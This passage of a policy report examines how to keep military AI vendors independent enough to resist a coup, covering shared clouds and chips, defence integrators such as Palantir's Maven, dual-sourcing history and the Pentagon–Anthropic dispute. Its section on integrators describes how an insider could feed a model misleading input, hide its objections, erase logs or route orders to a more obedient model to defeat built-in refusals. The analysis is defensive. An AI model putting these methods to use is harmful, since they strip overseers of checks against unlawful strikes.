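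The difference is larger if a plotter already controls a developer. Suppose the head of developer D is planning a coup and has an accomplice at cloud X. In the first arrangement, the accomplice can shut down A, B and C, leaving only the machines that use D running. In the third arrangement, the accomplice can shut down only A, and the machines that use B and C outnumber those that use D by two to one.

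In all three arrangements, withholding chip deliveries would not stop any of the force in the short run. But if the chip designer had a kill switch, it could stop the whole force in any of them, including the half that runs on the forces' own hardware. Putting B and C on a second designer's chips would limit the damage to half the force.

A security force that owns its hardware can still depend on a single operator. If one military command runs the data centres for both B and C, its commander could shut down or tamper with half the force, as a cloud company could have before. B and C should therefore have separate data centres under separate commands.

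Real developers are less exposed than those in the example if they can move to another cloud quickly. Anthropic has built software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). But Anthropic's prospectus says that moving work between providers would be "costly, time-consuming", according to Hindustan Times. A second cloud helps during a coup only if a cleared copy of the model is already running there.

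Drones that carry their own models would keep flying through a cloud failure, but they might lose help with planning, intelligence and coordination.

### Whether shared suppliers would stay neutral

Suppliers may make too much money from developers to turn against them. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about 11 per cent. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, argues that the large technology companies hold stakes in AI developers partly as a hedge against the failure of their own AI work. A company with shares in two rivals has some reason to want both to survive.

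Elon Musk's dealings with Anthropic are the best evidence for this view. In February he called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". By May SpaceX was renting a whole data centre to Anthropic, and a customer reported to be Anthropic provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter (IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026)). Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that even if Musk changed his mind, neither side could end the contracts before late April 2027.

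But the large clouds increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor, and it has struggled to get enough capacity from them, according to RTTNews's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that relying on a few partners could cause conflicts of interest that affect its access to computing, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that the prospectus also warns investors that suppliers' computing could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated".

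Commercial interest is a good reason to expect neutrality in ordinary times, but a much weaker one during a coup. If Microsoft receives $10 billion a quarter from OpenAI, cutting OpenAI off for three days would cost it about $330 million, less than half a per cent of Microsoft's total quarterly revenue. Lawsuits and lost customers could cost far more, but they would come later. A plotter inside a cloud company wouldn't be trying to maximise its profits, and a government might order the company to cut a developer off.

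Developers are using a wider range of chips, which reduces their dependence on Nvidia and would help if one design had a serious flaw. It reduces their dependence on particular clouds less, because Amazon mostly offers Trainium through its own cloud, and Google has mostly done the same with TPUs. It doesn't reduce their dependence on TSMC, which makes the main chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Anthropic says TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand.

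### Hardware in the forces' own hands

The forces could do most to make vendors independent at this layer by owning the hardware that runs their models. Each vendor's models would run at separate sites, under separate commands, on chips that can't be switched off remotely. The ministry should buy from at least two chip designers and keep enough spare chips to last through a long interruption at TSMC.

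It is becoming easier for an army to run models on its own chips. Google now installs TPUs in customers' own data centres, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026), so an army could own them without using Google's cloud. Running a finished model also takes much less computing than training one. Developers could keep sharing clouds for training, because losing a cloud would delay their next model without disabling the one already in service.

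The main drawback is that developers would have to hand over their weights, their most valuable secret, and would lose the power to switch their models off. A company that realised a president was using its model in a coup could no longer withdraw it, so the ministry would have to rely on the model being trained to refuse his orders and on the officers running each site to refuse them too.

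## Defence software integrators that sit above several models

A force that runs several vendors' models on its own hardware still needs software to connect those models to its data, users and weapons. Companies called integrators sell that software, and the best-known American one is Palantir. More than 100,000 personnel use its Maven Smart System, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

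### One request, three models

An integrator's platform gathers data, selects the input each model receives and chooses which model handles each request. It also connects models to tools and weapons, sets users' permissions and keeps the logs.

Suppose an analyst asks an integrator's platform for ways to destroy a missile launcher that a drone has spotted. The platform uses three language models from different developers. Model A summarises the intelligence, model B proposes strikes, and model C checks the proposals against the rules of engagement. An officer then approves a strike.

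| Step | What the platform does | What a plotter inside the integrator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Checks which data and models the analyst may use | Switch off C by removing it from every account |
| Gathering data | Combines drone video, radar and the positions of friendly forces | Starve all three models of a feed, or insert a false one |
| Preparing the request | Picks a few documents out of thousands and adds instructions | Starve C of a report that civilians are nearby |
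| Choosing a model | Sends each task to A, B or C | Favour A by giving it C's work too |
| Using tools | Lets B look up which aircraft are in range | Override B by blocking the lookup or changing the result |
| Approval | Shows the officer the options and C's objections | Override C by leaving its objections off the screen |
| Logging | Records the request, the answers and the approval | Erase the evidence |

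Switching a model off is the easiest of these to notice, because users would complain. Withholding information from it could go unnoticed for much longer. C's developer may have trained C to refuse any attack on its own country's parliament, but C can refuse only if its input identifies the target. If the platform labels the building an enemy command post and leaves out the address, C may approve the strike.

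The officer who approves the targets is a further check. Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). But the officer uses the same platform and may trust it too much. Bloomberg reported that Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI before an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 123 children. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, called that account inaccurate and said human error was likely, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*.

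### How Maven grew

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have AI search drone video for objects of interest. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 sources of data in 2024. A user can select a target that AI has detected, compare the weapons available and order the strike, all in one interface.

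Maven also greatly reduces the number of people involved in targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. Sankar claims that one person can now plan a thousand strikes in four hours, which used to take 50 people two weeks. This greatly helps an army at war, but it also leaves far fewer people who might question an order.

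Every American combatant command uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Since 1 October 2026 the Marine Corps has offered it to all its commands, including the reserves (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). NATO bought a version in 2025. In December 2026 Poland gave Palantir a $300 million contract covering every branch of the Polish armed forces (Udinmwen, *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*, 2026).

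Claude reached classified users largely through Palantir. Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership in November 2024, and Anthropic became the first frontier developer with models on classified networks. Claude then powered Maven's language features until the Pentagon moved to replace Claude in 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and never would be again. He was talking about models, and the Pentagon has not made the same promise about integrators.

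Sankar says the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron. If he is right, the Pentagon has gone from one main supplier of language models to at least four, while Palantir still runs the platform.

### Who owns the platform

Accounts of who owns Maven conflict. A Marine Corps message describes it as government-owned and contractor-operated, with data and interfaces that belong to the Defense Department (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026). But Toh and Mullins write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product" in a demonstration (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*,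 2026).

The most likely explanation is that the government owns the data, the connections and its own installation, while Palantir owns the underlying software. The Marine Corps buys licences, which it would hardly need if the government owned the software outright. Its *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025) also lists Foundry, a commercial Palantir product, among Maven's components.

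For preventing a coup, who operates the platform matters more than who owns it. If Palantir's engineers install the updates and can change what users see, government ownership of the system won't stop a plotter among those engineers.

### Contracts and rivals

Palantir's closest rival is Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons. Its Lattice software combines data from many sensors and lets one operator direct many machines. Anduril built Lattice to control hardware from the start, whereas Maven began with intelligence and moved towards weapons. Anduril publishes a software kit that lets other companies connect their products to Lattice.

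Scale AI leads a third effort, Thunderforge, which uses AI agents to help military staff draft plans and test them in simulations. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, announced it in March 2025 for the Indo-Pacific and European commands. Three months later Meta, a frontier developer, bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, which gives Scale AI a reason to favour Meta's models.

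| Programme | Lead integrator | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System, 2024 to 2029 | Palantir | Up to nearly $1.3 billion, raised from $480 million |
| Army enterprise agreement, 2025 | Palantir | Up to $10 billion |
| TITAN, a mobile station that turns sensor data into targets | Palantir, with Anduril | $192 million in production orders |
| Next Generation Command and Control, for the Army | Anduril, with Palantir software | Up to $1.8 billion |

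The Maven figures come from DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). The Army agreement merged 75 existing Palantir contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Most of these sums are upper limits, so the Pentagon may spend less. But it has requested $2.3 billion for 2027 alone for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

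Lockheed Martin could count as a fourth integrator, since the Army hired it in 2025 to build a separate prototype of Next Generation Command and Control. But the other three overlap a great deal. Anduril builds hardware for Palantir's TITAN (Smith, 2026, *Palantir, Anduril Win $192M in Army TITAN Production Orders*). Palantir's software forms part of the data layer in Anduril's Army system (The Vanguard USA, *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*), and Thunderforge uses Lattice. Palantir's chairman, Peter Thiel, runs an investment firm that was an early backer of Anduril. If a ministry hired both Palantir and Anduril, the two might not pass the tests of independence.

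### When many models make one vendor

The case for counting everything under one integrator as a single vendor has three premises:

1. The models get their information, and their ability to act, through the integrator's platform.
2. Someone inside the integrator can change what passes through without the forces or the developers noticing.
3. The forces can't switch to another route quickly enough to matter in a coup.

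If all three conditions hold, one person could disable or misdirect every model at once, so the models fail the test of independence no matter how different their developers are.

The first premise is mostly true of American targeting, and increasingly so. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, Croxton (2026) quotes Stanley as saying that Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. The premise is not true of a drone that carries its own model and can act without the platform.

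The second is harder to judge from outside. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, questions whether the Pentagon can get enough data about proprietary systems to monitor them. In September 2025 an Army memo on an early version of Next Generation Command and Control warned that the Army could not control who saw what or see what users were doing. Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated version. Although the memo was about weak security rather than sabotage, an army that can't see what its users are doing would struggle to catch a dishonest engineer.

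The third premise seems the strongest. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that if Maven became the platform all others depended on, it would lock Palantir in for a decade.

Even if all three premises are true, adding models protects against a plot inside one developer. The table uses the same made-up 5 per cent risk as before, but applies it separately to each model and each integrator. It assumes the models have equal shares of the force, and that a corrupt integrator controls every system it serves.

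| Arrangement | Chance that a plotter controls at least half the force (per cent) |
|---|---|
| One model, one integrator | 9.8 |
| Three models, one integrator | 5.7 |
| Three models, two integrators serving half the force each | 10.4 |
| Three models, each with its own integrator | 2.7 |

Going from one model to three removes most of the risk from developers, but no number of models can bring the total risk below the integrator's own 5 per cent. Dividing the force between two integrators increases the risk, because corrupting either one is enough to cause a deadlock. A second integrator is more useful if every unit can switch to it when the first fails or behaves strangely.

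### Can a model refuse through someone else's platform?

Defenders of the present arrangement can point out that an integrator doesn't control what a closed model refuses to do, because the developer trains that into it. This may already have affected a real operation. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) reports that officials, in their legal dispute with Anthropic, accused the company of endangering the operation to capture Maduro by triggering Claude's safeguards during it. This is one side's accusation, but if it is accurate, a developer's restrictions can hold up an operation even when the model runs inside someone else's platform.

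Palantir's Shyam Sankar said that replacing Claude at the Pentagon had no operational impact (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He has a commercial interest in saying so, and two weeks later Toh and Mullins still thought it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute. The easier a platform makes it to swap models, the less a model's refusal protects anyone, because a plotter can send the order to a more obedient model. With an open-weight model, the integrator could also try to train the refusals away.

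### Owning the data and the interfaces

Another remedy is for the government to own the data and the interfaces, so that it can replace the integrator. The Pentagon has tried this, at least on paper. According to the Marine Corps' description of Maven, the government owns both. The government also controls part of the sign-in process. In 2025 a Marine had to register with an identity service run by a government intelligence agency before requesting a Maven account, and someone then reviewed the request by hand.

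Other companies can evidently add tools to Maven through its interfaces. In demonstrations that Palantir published in March 2026, other companies' software sent detections of objects into Maven, where AI agents could analyse them. Replacing the platform itself would be much harder, since it would also mean rebuilding workflows and retraining users. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and maintain military data systems, and accept that this would be slower and cost more at first.

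Since 2019, US law has required new major weapons programmes to use modular open designs as far as practicable, so that the Pentagon can replace one part without rebuilding the rest. In January 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 14 of the 20 programmes it reviewed had used the approach to at least some extent, but that most had not planned for it fully. The requirement may also apply less strictly to a software subscription than to a new aircraft. Even where the approach works, replacing a supplier takes months or years, which is too slow to help during a coup.

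Roslyn Layton is more optimistic, arguing in Federal News Network that the Pentagon's mix of suppliers will stop any company from becoming indispensable. She lists OpenAI and Google for models, Nvidia for chips, and Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon for deployment, but not Palantir or any other company whose platform brings the models together for targeting.

### A second route to the models

The Pentagon has funded more than one integrator, but the overlap between Palantir and Anduril limits what it has gained. Some of its own rules also discourage a second platform. In July 2026 the Marine Corps issued a manual that lists Maven among its standard tools and is meant to "eliminate redundant procurement", according to its *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software Information Resource Manual*. In accounting terms, a spare integrator is redundant. Users may not want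 a second platform either. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told DefenseScoop that Maven is growing because people like it.

A cheaper protection would be a simple, government-run connection to each model that bypasses the integrator. The Pentagon already has something like this for other work in GenAI.mil, a central portal that offers models from OpenAI, xAI and Google (ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*). For targeting, officials could send a model the raw sensor data and the proposed strike directly, then compare its answer with the one shown on the integrator's platform. If one answer supported the strike and the other opposed it, officials would have a reason to stop the strike and find out what the platform had left out. The government would have to collect the raw data itself and keep its own copy of the logs where the integrator's staff could not alter them.

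## What military dual sourcing shows about keeping a second supplier

Armed forces were paying to keep second suppliers in business long before anyone proposed it for AI. Dual sourcing means deliberately buying the same kind of item from two competing companies. American purchases of jet engines and rockets give some idea of what this costs and how long governments keep it up.

### How dual sourcing works

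A ministry usually has to create the second supplier. It can have the original company teach a rival to build the same product, an arrangement called leader-follower, or it can pay a rival to develop a different product that does the same job. Either way, the ministry normally pays for a second set of factory tooling and for tests to qualify the rival's product.

Each year the ministry asks both companies what they would charge for different shares of the order, such as a quarter, a half or all of it. The company with the better offer gets the larger share, and the other gets enough work to keep its production line open.

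Leader-follower would not protect against a secret loyalty, because the follower copies the leader's design along with anything hidden in it. Similarly, several vendors can inherit a loyalty from one open-weight model. *Back to the Future?*, by Letts, McGinn and Beutel, recommends moving away from leader-follower in American defence buying in general.

### When splitting an order saves money

Splitting an order gives up some economies of scale in return for competition. Anton, Brusco and Lopomo (2009), in *Split-Award Procurement Auctions with Uncertain Scale Economies*, compare the cost of the two arrangements. If θ is what a supplier would spend to fill the whole order and C(θ) is what it would spend to fill half, splitting between suppliers A and B is cheaper when:

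C(θ_A) + C(θ_B) < the smaller of θ_A and θ_B

Suppose supplier A could fill the whole order for $100 million and supplier B for $104 million. If half the order would cost A $55 million and B $57 million, splitting it costs $12 million more than buying everything from A. But if both factories are short of capacity, half might cost A only $46 million and B $48 million, and splitting saves $6 million.

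The ministry pays what suppliers charge, not what production costs them, and suppliers can keep the price of a split order high without talking to each other. Anton and Yao's *Coordination in split award auctions* (1992) points out that this price is the sum of two offers, so either supplier can veto a split by asking an absurdly high price for its part. Critics also worry that companies "bid to lose", asking a high price for the whole order because they would be happy with half.

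This isn't always bad for the buyer. In Anton and colleagues' model, a buyer using an auction that allows split orders pays less than in a winner-take-all auction if the order is split, but more if one company wins everything. The buyer therefore pays less on average only if splits are likely enough.

Splitting an award can also help the buyer later by keeping the losing company available for the next competition. *Split-Award Auctions for Supplier Retention* treats this as a trade-off, because splitting raises the price of the current purchase, but giving one company everything can drive the others away.

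The evidence on missiles is mixed. Lyon (2006), in *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?*, found that dual sourcing tactical missiles reduced what the government paid. A Virginia Tech thesis, *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990), found losses in all four missile programmes it examined. Lyon's result deserves more weight because he corrected for how the Pentagon chooses which missiles to dual source.

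While commercial customers and investors pay for training at two frontier AI developers, a ministry that buys from both pays extra only for testing, security clearance and integration. Training a frontier model is a huge fixed cost, but the ministry would have to pay to duplicate it only if the market stopped supporting the second developer.

### The Great Engine War

In the 1970s the US Air Force relied on one engine, Pratt & Whitney's F100, for its F-15 and F-16 fighters, and was unhappy with both the engine and the company. Congress funded General Electric (GE) to turn an existing engine into a rival, the F110. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program* (2012) reports that the Pentagon spent more than $376 million developing the F110 and $600 million improving the F100 so it could compete.

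The two companies then competed for each year's order.

| Fiscal year | Pratt & Whitney engines | GE engines | Pratt & Whitney's share (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 40 | 120 | 25 |
| 1986 | 159 | 184 | 46 |
| 1987 | 160 | 205 | 44 |
| 1988 | 181 | 147 | 55 |
| 1989 | 159 | 100 | 61 |
| 1990 | 70 | 39 | 64 |
| Total | 769 | 795 | 49 |

Pratt & Whitney tried something like the veto that Anton and Yao describe. If it received even one engine less than the whole 1985 order, its warranty would cost about three times what the Air Force expected to spend on repairs. The Air Force gave it a quarter of the order. (Pratt & Whitney had already sold another 120 engines for that year under an older contract.)

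*Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (GAO, 1984) found that the split cost more that year than giving either company the whole order, but the Air Force expected savings in later rounds. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) told Congress that the competition had saved nearly 30 per cent on buying the engines, about 16 per cent on operating them and about 21 per cent over their whole lives.

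Even so, the Congressional Research Service notes that most studies treated better contractor behaviour, not lower cost, as the main benefit. Pratt & Whitney offered improvements earlier than the Air Force had been led to expect. The minimum interval between overhauls of an engine's hottest parts rose from 1,800 cycles of use to 4,000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Competition Saves Money and Increases Capability*.

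This was an unusually easy case for dual sourcing. *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* (Camm and Glennan 1993) attributes the success partly to low technical risk, since both companies were modifying engines they already had. GE's engine also shared parts with the one in the B-1 bomber, which spread the cost of supporting it.

### The engine that Congress stopped funding

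The Pentagon tried to repeat this with the F-35 fighter. From 1996 it paid GE and Rolls-Royce to develop the F136, an interchangeable alternative to Pratt & Whitney's F135 engine. The administration proposed ending the F136 programme in its budget for 2007, and Congress asked for three independent studies of the cost.

| Study | Saving needed to break even (per cent) | Saving in past competitions (per cent) |
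|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's cost analysis group | 21.1, or 25.6 after discounting | No estimate |
| Institute for Defense Analyses | 40 after discounting | 14.6 |
| GAO | 10.3 to 12.3 | 30 on purchases, 21 over the engines' lives |

All three used the same data, but they differed partly over how much the second engine would cost to set up. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, counted $8.8 billion of direct and indirect investment. GAO put the remaining investment at $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion. The institute's 40 per cent also assumed that the companies would compete only for the engines. If they competed for maintenance too, the figure fell to 18 per cent, the top of the range of savings the institute expected.

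By 2010 the Pentagon estimated that buying two engines for the F-35 would cost about the same over the life of the aircraft as buying one. It still opposed the second engine, the F136, because it would have to spend another $2.9 billion over six years before any competition could start. Congress had provided about $2.5 billion by 2009, and had kept funding the programme for four years against the administration's wishes. In February 2011, however, the House voted 233 to 198 to remove the funding. The Pentagon cancelled the engine in April, when it was almost 80 per cent complete according to its makers.

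Many officials feared that short-term budget pressure had driven the cancellation, according to *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was*, a 2025 article in a defence acquisition journal. Its supporters also had reasonable arguments. Most American military jets already used a single type of engine, and the Navy didn't want to store parts for two types on its carriers.

The F136's supporters also warned that one flaw could ground every F-35, an aircraft that was supposed to make up 95 per cent of American fighters by 2035. Nobody could calculate the probability of such a grounding, so the risk counted for little against the immediate cost. The risk of an AI-enabled coup is just as hard to quantify, so a ministry that has to justify a second AI vendor by cost savings will probably lose the argument in the same way.

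### Rockets: from six suppliers to one, then three

The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) counts six American suppliers of expendable launch vehicles (rockets that fly once) in 1990 and two in 1998, Boeing and Lockheed Martin. It lists the same two for 2020, although they had merged their military launch businesses into a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA), in 2006 and so counted as one supplier under the test of ownership. Until 2015, ULA was the only company certified to launch the military's most important satellites.

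SpaceX ended the monopoly, with help from customers outside the military. From 2006 NASA paid it about $400 million towards a rocket and a cargo capsule, and commercial satellite operators also bought launches. In 2014 SpaceX sued over an Air Force plan to buy 36 rocket cores from ULA without competition. The Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket the next year. In 2020 the military gave ULA 60 per cent of a five-year series of launches and SpaceX 40 per cent.

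The awards of April 2025 added a third company, Blue Origin.

| Company | Missions | Share (per cent) | Expected value ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 28 | 52 | 5.9 |
| ULA | 19 | 35 | 5.4 |
| Blue Origin | 7 | 13 | 2.4 |

Having two launch suppliers has already proved useful. When ULA's new Vulcan rocket ran late, the Space Force moved some GPS satellites to SpaceX. But SpaceX, which broke ULA's monopoly, now has more than half the missions and could end up with a monopoly itself. The effective number of suppliers, based on each company's share of missions, is 2.4.

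The case shows that a government can reopen a monopolized market to competition quite cheaply if the newcomer has other customers. But more than eight years passed between the creation of ULA and the certification of a rival. A ministry may not have that long to bring in a second AI supplier if the leading developer's advantage compounds.

### Why 51 contractors became five

Rockets were part of a wider trend. According to a Department of Defense report, the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, which contract directly with the Pentagon for major systems, has fallen from 51 to five since the 1990s. The 51 did not all compete with one another, since no category of weapon in the report had more than 13 suppliers in 1990. But most categories shrank a great deal. The number of suppliers fell from 13 to three for tactical missiles, from eight to two for surface ships, and from three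 to one for tracked combat vehicles.

Companies merged more when defence budgets fell. Deals averaged $10 billion to $11 billion a year during downturns, compared with $4.5 billion a year in the nine years of growth after the September 11 attacks. Some losing bidders also left the market because they couldn't afford to keep designers and factories idle until the next big programme.

The department adds that studies have not found a strong link between consolidation and higher prices. A ministry that watches only prices could therefore lose most of its suppliers without noticing.

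### How far this carries over to AI

In both the engine and rocket cases, the government paid to keep a competitor available. AI differs because private money pays for most of the competition, so a developer can lose a defence contract without closing. GE was in a similar position. The military accounted for about 15 per cent of its engine business, against about 50 per cent of Pratt & Whitney's. GE was in no danger of disappearing when it lost the F136, but it risked losing the expertise of about 200 military engineers whose skills would not transfer to its civilian engines. An AI developer that loses a defence contract might likewise survive but disband the team that knows how to make its models work for an army.

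Tight budgets seem to threaten a second AI supplier as much as a second supplier of military equipment. The second supplier is easy to cut because the first is still delivering. The danger would be greater if AI investment and defence spending fell together, since the ministry would then have the least to offer when developers most needed support.

A ministry has far less buying power over AI developers than the Air Force had over Pratt & Whitney. In September 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, a figure the company has not confirmed. A contract with a $200 million ceiling is worth about 0.3 per cent of that, even if the Pentagon spends all of it in one year. The share is 0.5 per cent if OpenAI's reported third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion is annualised to $40 billion. The Pentagon would have to spend about $6 billion a year with OpenAI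 to matter as much to it as the military did to GE.

One advantage of this weakness is that a developer that gets 0.5 per cent of its revenue from the army can refuse an unlawful order without losing much revenue. But the army can't stop the developer from leaving the defence market, or save it from bankruptcy by giving it a larger share of a small contract.

The biggest difference is that the Air Force bought from both GE and Pratt & Whitney to get better engines, lower prices and a spare source, whereas a ministry might also want its AI vendors to check each other's models for hidden loyalties. Competition gives vendors a motive to expose each other's failings but not the access they would need, so the ministry would have to write that access into its contracts.

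Splitting orders by price could undermine the purpose of keeping a second supplier. GE won 75 per cent of the orders in the first engine competition, well above the working threshold's limit of just under half for any AI vendor. This mattered little for engines because replacing a fleet takes years, but a ministry could switch most of its drones to the cheapest vendor's model in a single software update. It should therefore cap each vendor's share of the systems in service and let price decide the split only within that cap.

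### What an extra frontier developer would cost

Suppose the market would support one developer too few, and a ministry decided to pay for another. The yearly subsidy would be:

research cost − (revenue × margin)

The table is based on an assumed margin of 50 per cent after the cost of serving customers. This is well below Anthropic's recent 85 per cent because a struggling developer would probably have to cut its prices.

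| Case | Research cost ($bn a year) | Revenue ($bn a year) | Subsidy ($bn a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs stay near their 2026 level | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Costs double | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Costs reach the level that Anthropic's commitments imply | 70 | 40 | 50 |

The $15 billion is the roughly $12 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on research computing in the first half of 2026, plus a guess for salaries. The $70 billion is based on the $68 billion a year that Anthropic's computing commitments may require. The revenue figures are also guesses. If the developer had no customers, the ministry would pay the whole research cost.

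In the middle case, the subsidy would be $20 billion a year. That is about 2 per cent of an American defence budget of roughly $1 trillion, and more than most countries spend on their entire armed forces. It is also about 40 times the yearly cost of finishing the F136 engine, which Congress decided not to pay. Congress seems unlikely to keep funding a permanent subsidy this large the first time the budget is tight.

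It would also make the developer less independent. In the middle case, half its income would come from the ministry, and a president who controlled the payments could threaten to stop them. Fixing the payments by law for several years at a time would reduce this danger but not remove it.

### Cheaper ways to keep a second developer

Blocking mergers between frontier developers costs almost nothing. The Department of Defense recommends closer scrutiny of mergers among its own contractors, and similar scrutiny could stop a leading developer from buying its nearest rival, though it can't help a developer that runs out of money.

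A ministry could also pay to keep a military team working inside a developer that had lost the main contract. In 2016 the Air Force gave GE and Pratt & Whitney contracts worth $1.01 billion each, or roughly $200 million a year, to design and test prototype fighter engines over about five years, according to *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was*. The article argues that such payments should continue after the government picks a winner, so that the loser stays viable, but notes that the programme gave the companies little practice at manufacturing or maintaining engines. An AI developer on a similar contract should therefore run its own model in a small part of the force as well as audit the winner's model.

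Reserved computing would cost more but help a developer more directly. The ministry would rent or own a data centre and lend it to whichever independent developer was most at risk of falling behind. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Oracle is reportedly worth $300 billion over five years for 4.5 gigawatts, or about $13 billion a year per gigawatt. At that price, 150 megawatts would cost about $2 billion a year. That is only about 5 per cent of what Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI at full delivery, so the reserve would not keep a developer at the frontier for long. It might keep a team together through a year without investor funding. In normal times, auditors could use the chips.

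The cheapest fallback is an older or weaker model that has already passed the army's tests. *Second sourcing and the experience curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) showed that a buyer can hold down a developer's price by credibly threatening to switch to an alternative, even one that costs more. To keep such a model available, the ministry would need a copy of the weights and the legal right to keep using and modifying them after the developer closed. It should negotiate those rights before choosing a main vendor, while it can still go to a competitor. The ministry would also have to replace the stored model regularly as frontier models improved.

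## Feasibility in the United States

The three companies clearly at the frontier are all American, and the Pentagon already buys AI from several companies, so the United States should be the easiest place to build a balance between vendors. But in 2026 the Pentagon expelled one of the three, Anthropic, for refusing its terms.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). But on classified networks it relied mainly on Anthropic, which had earned a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

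In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws, and that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

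On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. In early March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws, which the Pentagon had never done to an American company.

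On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from seven companies on its secret and top-secret networks. Tanya Noury of Military Times lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle soon became the eighth. On 31 August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil for unclassified work, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

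### The lawsuits and the migration in December 2026

Anthropic sued over both designations and has won one case and lost the other. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the first designation was illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after delivery, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other companies' models.

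On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the law in that case required the secretary only to make a reasonable finding that Claude posed a risk, not to show that Anthropic meant any harm. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it.

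On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and it was still pending later that month. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

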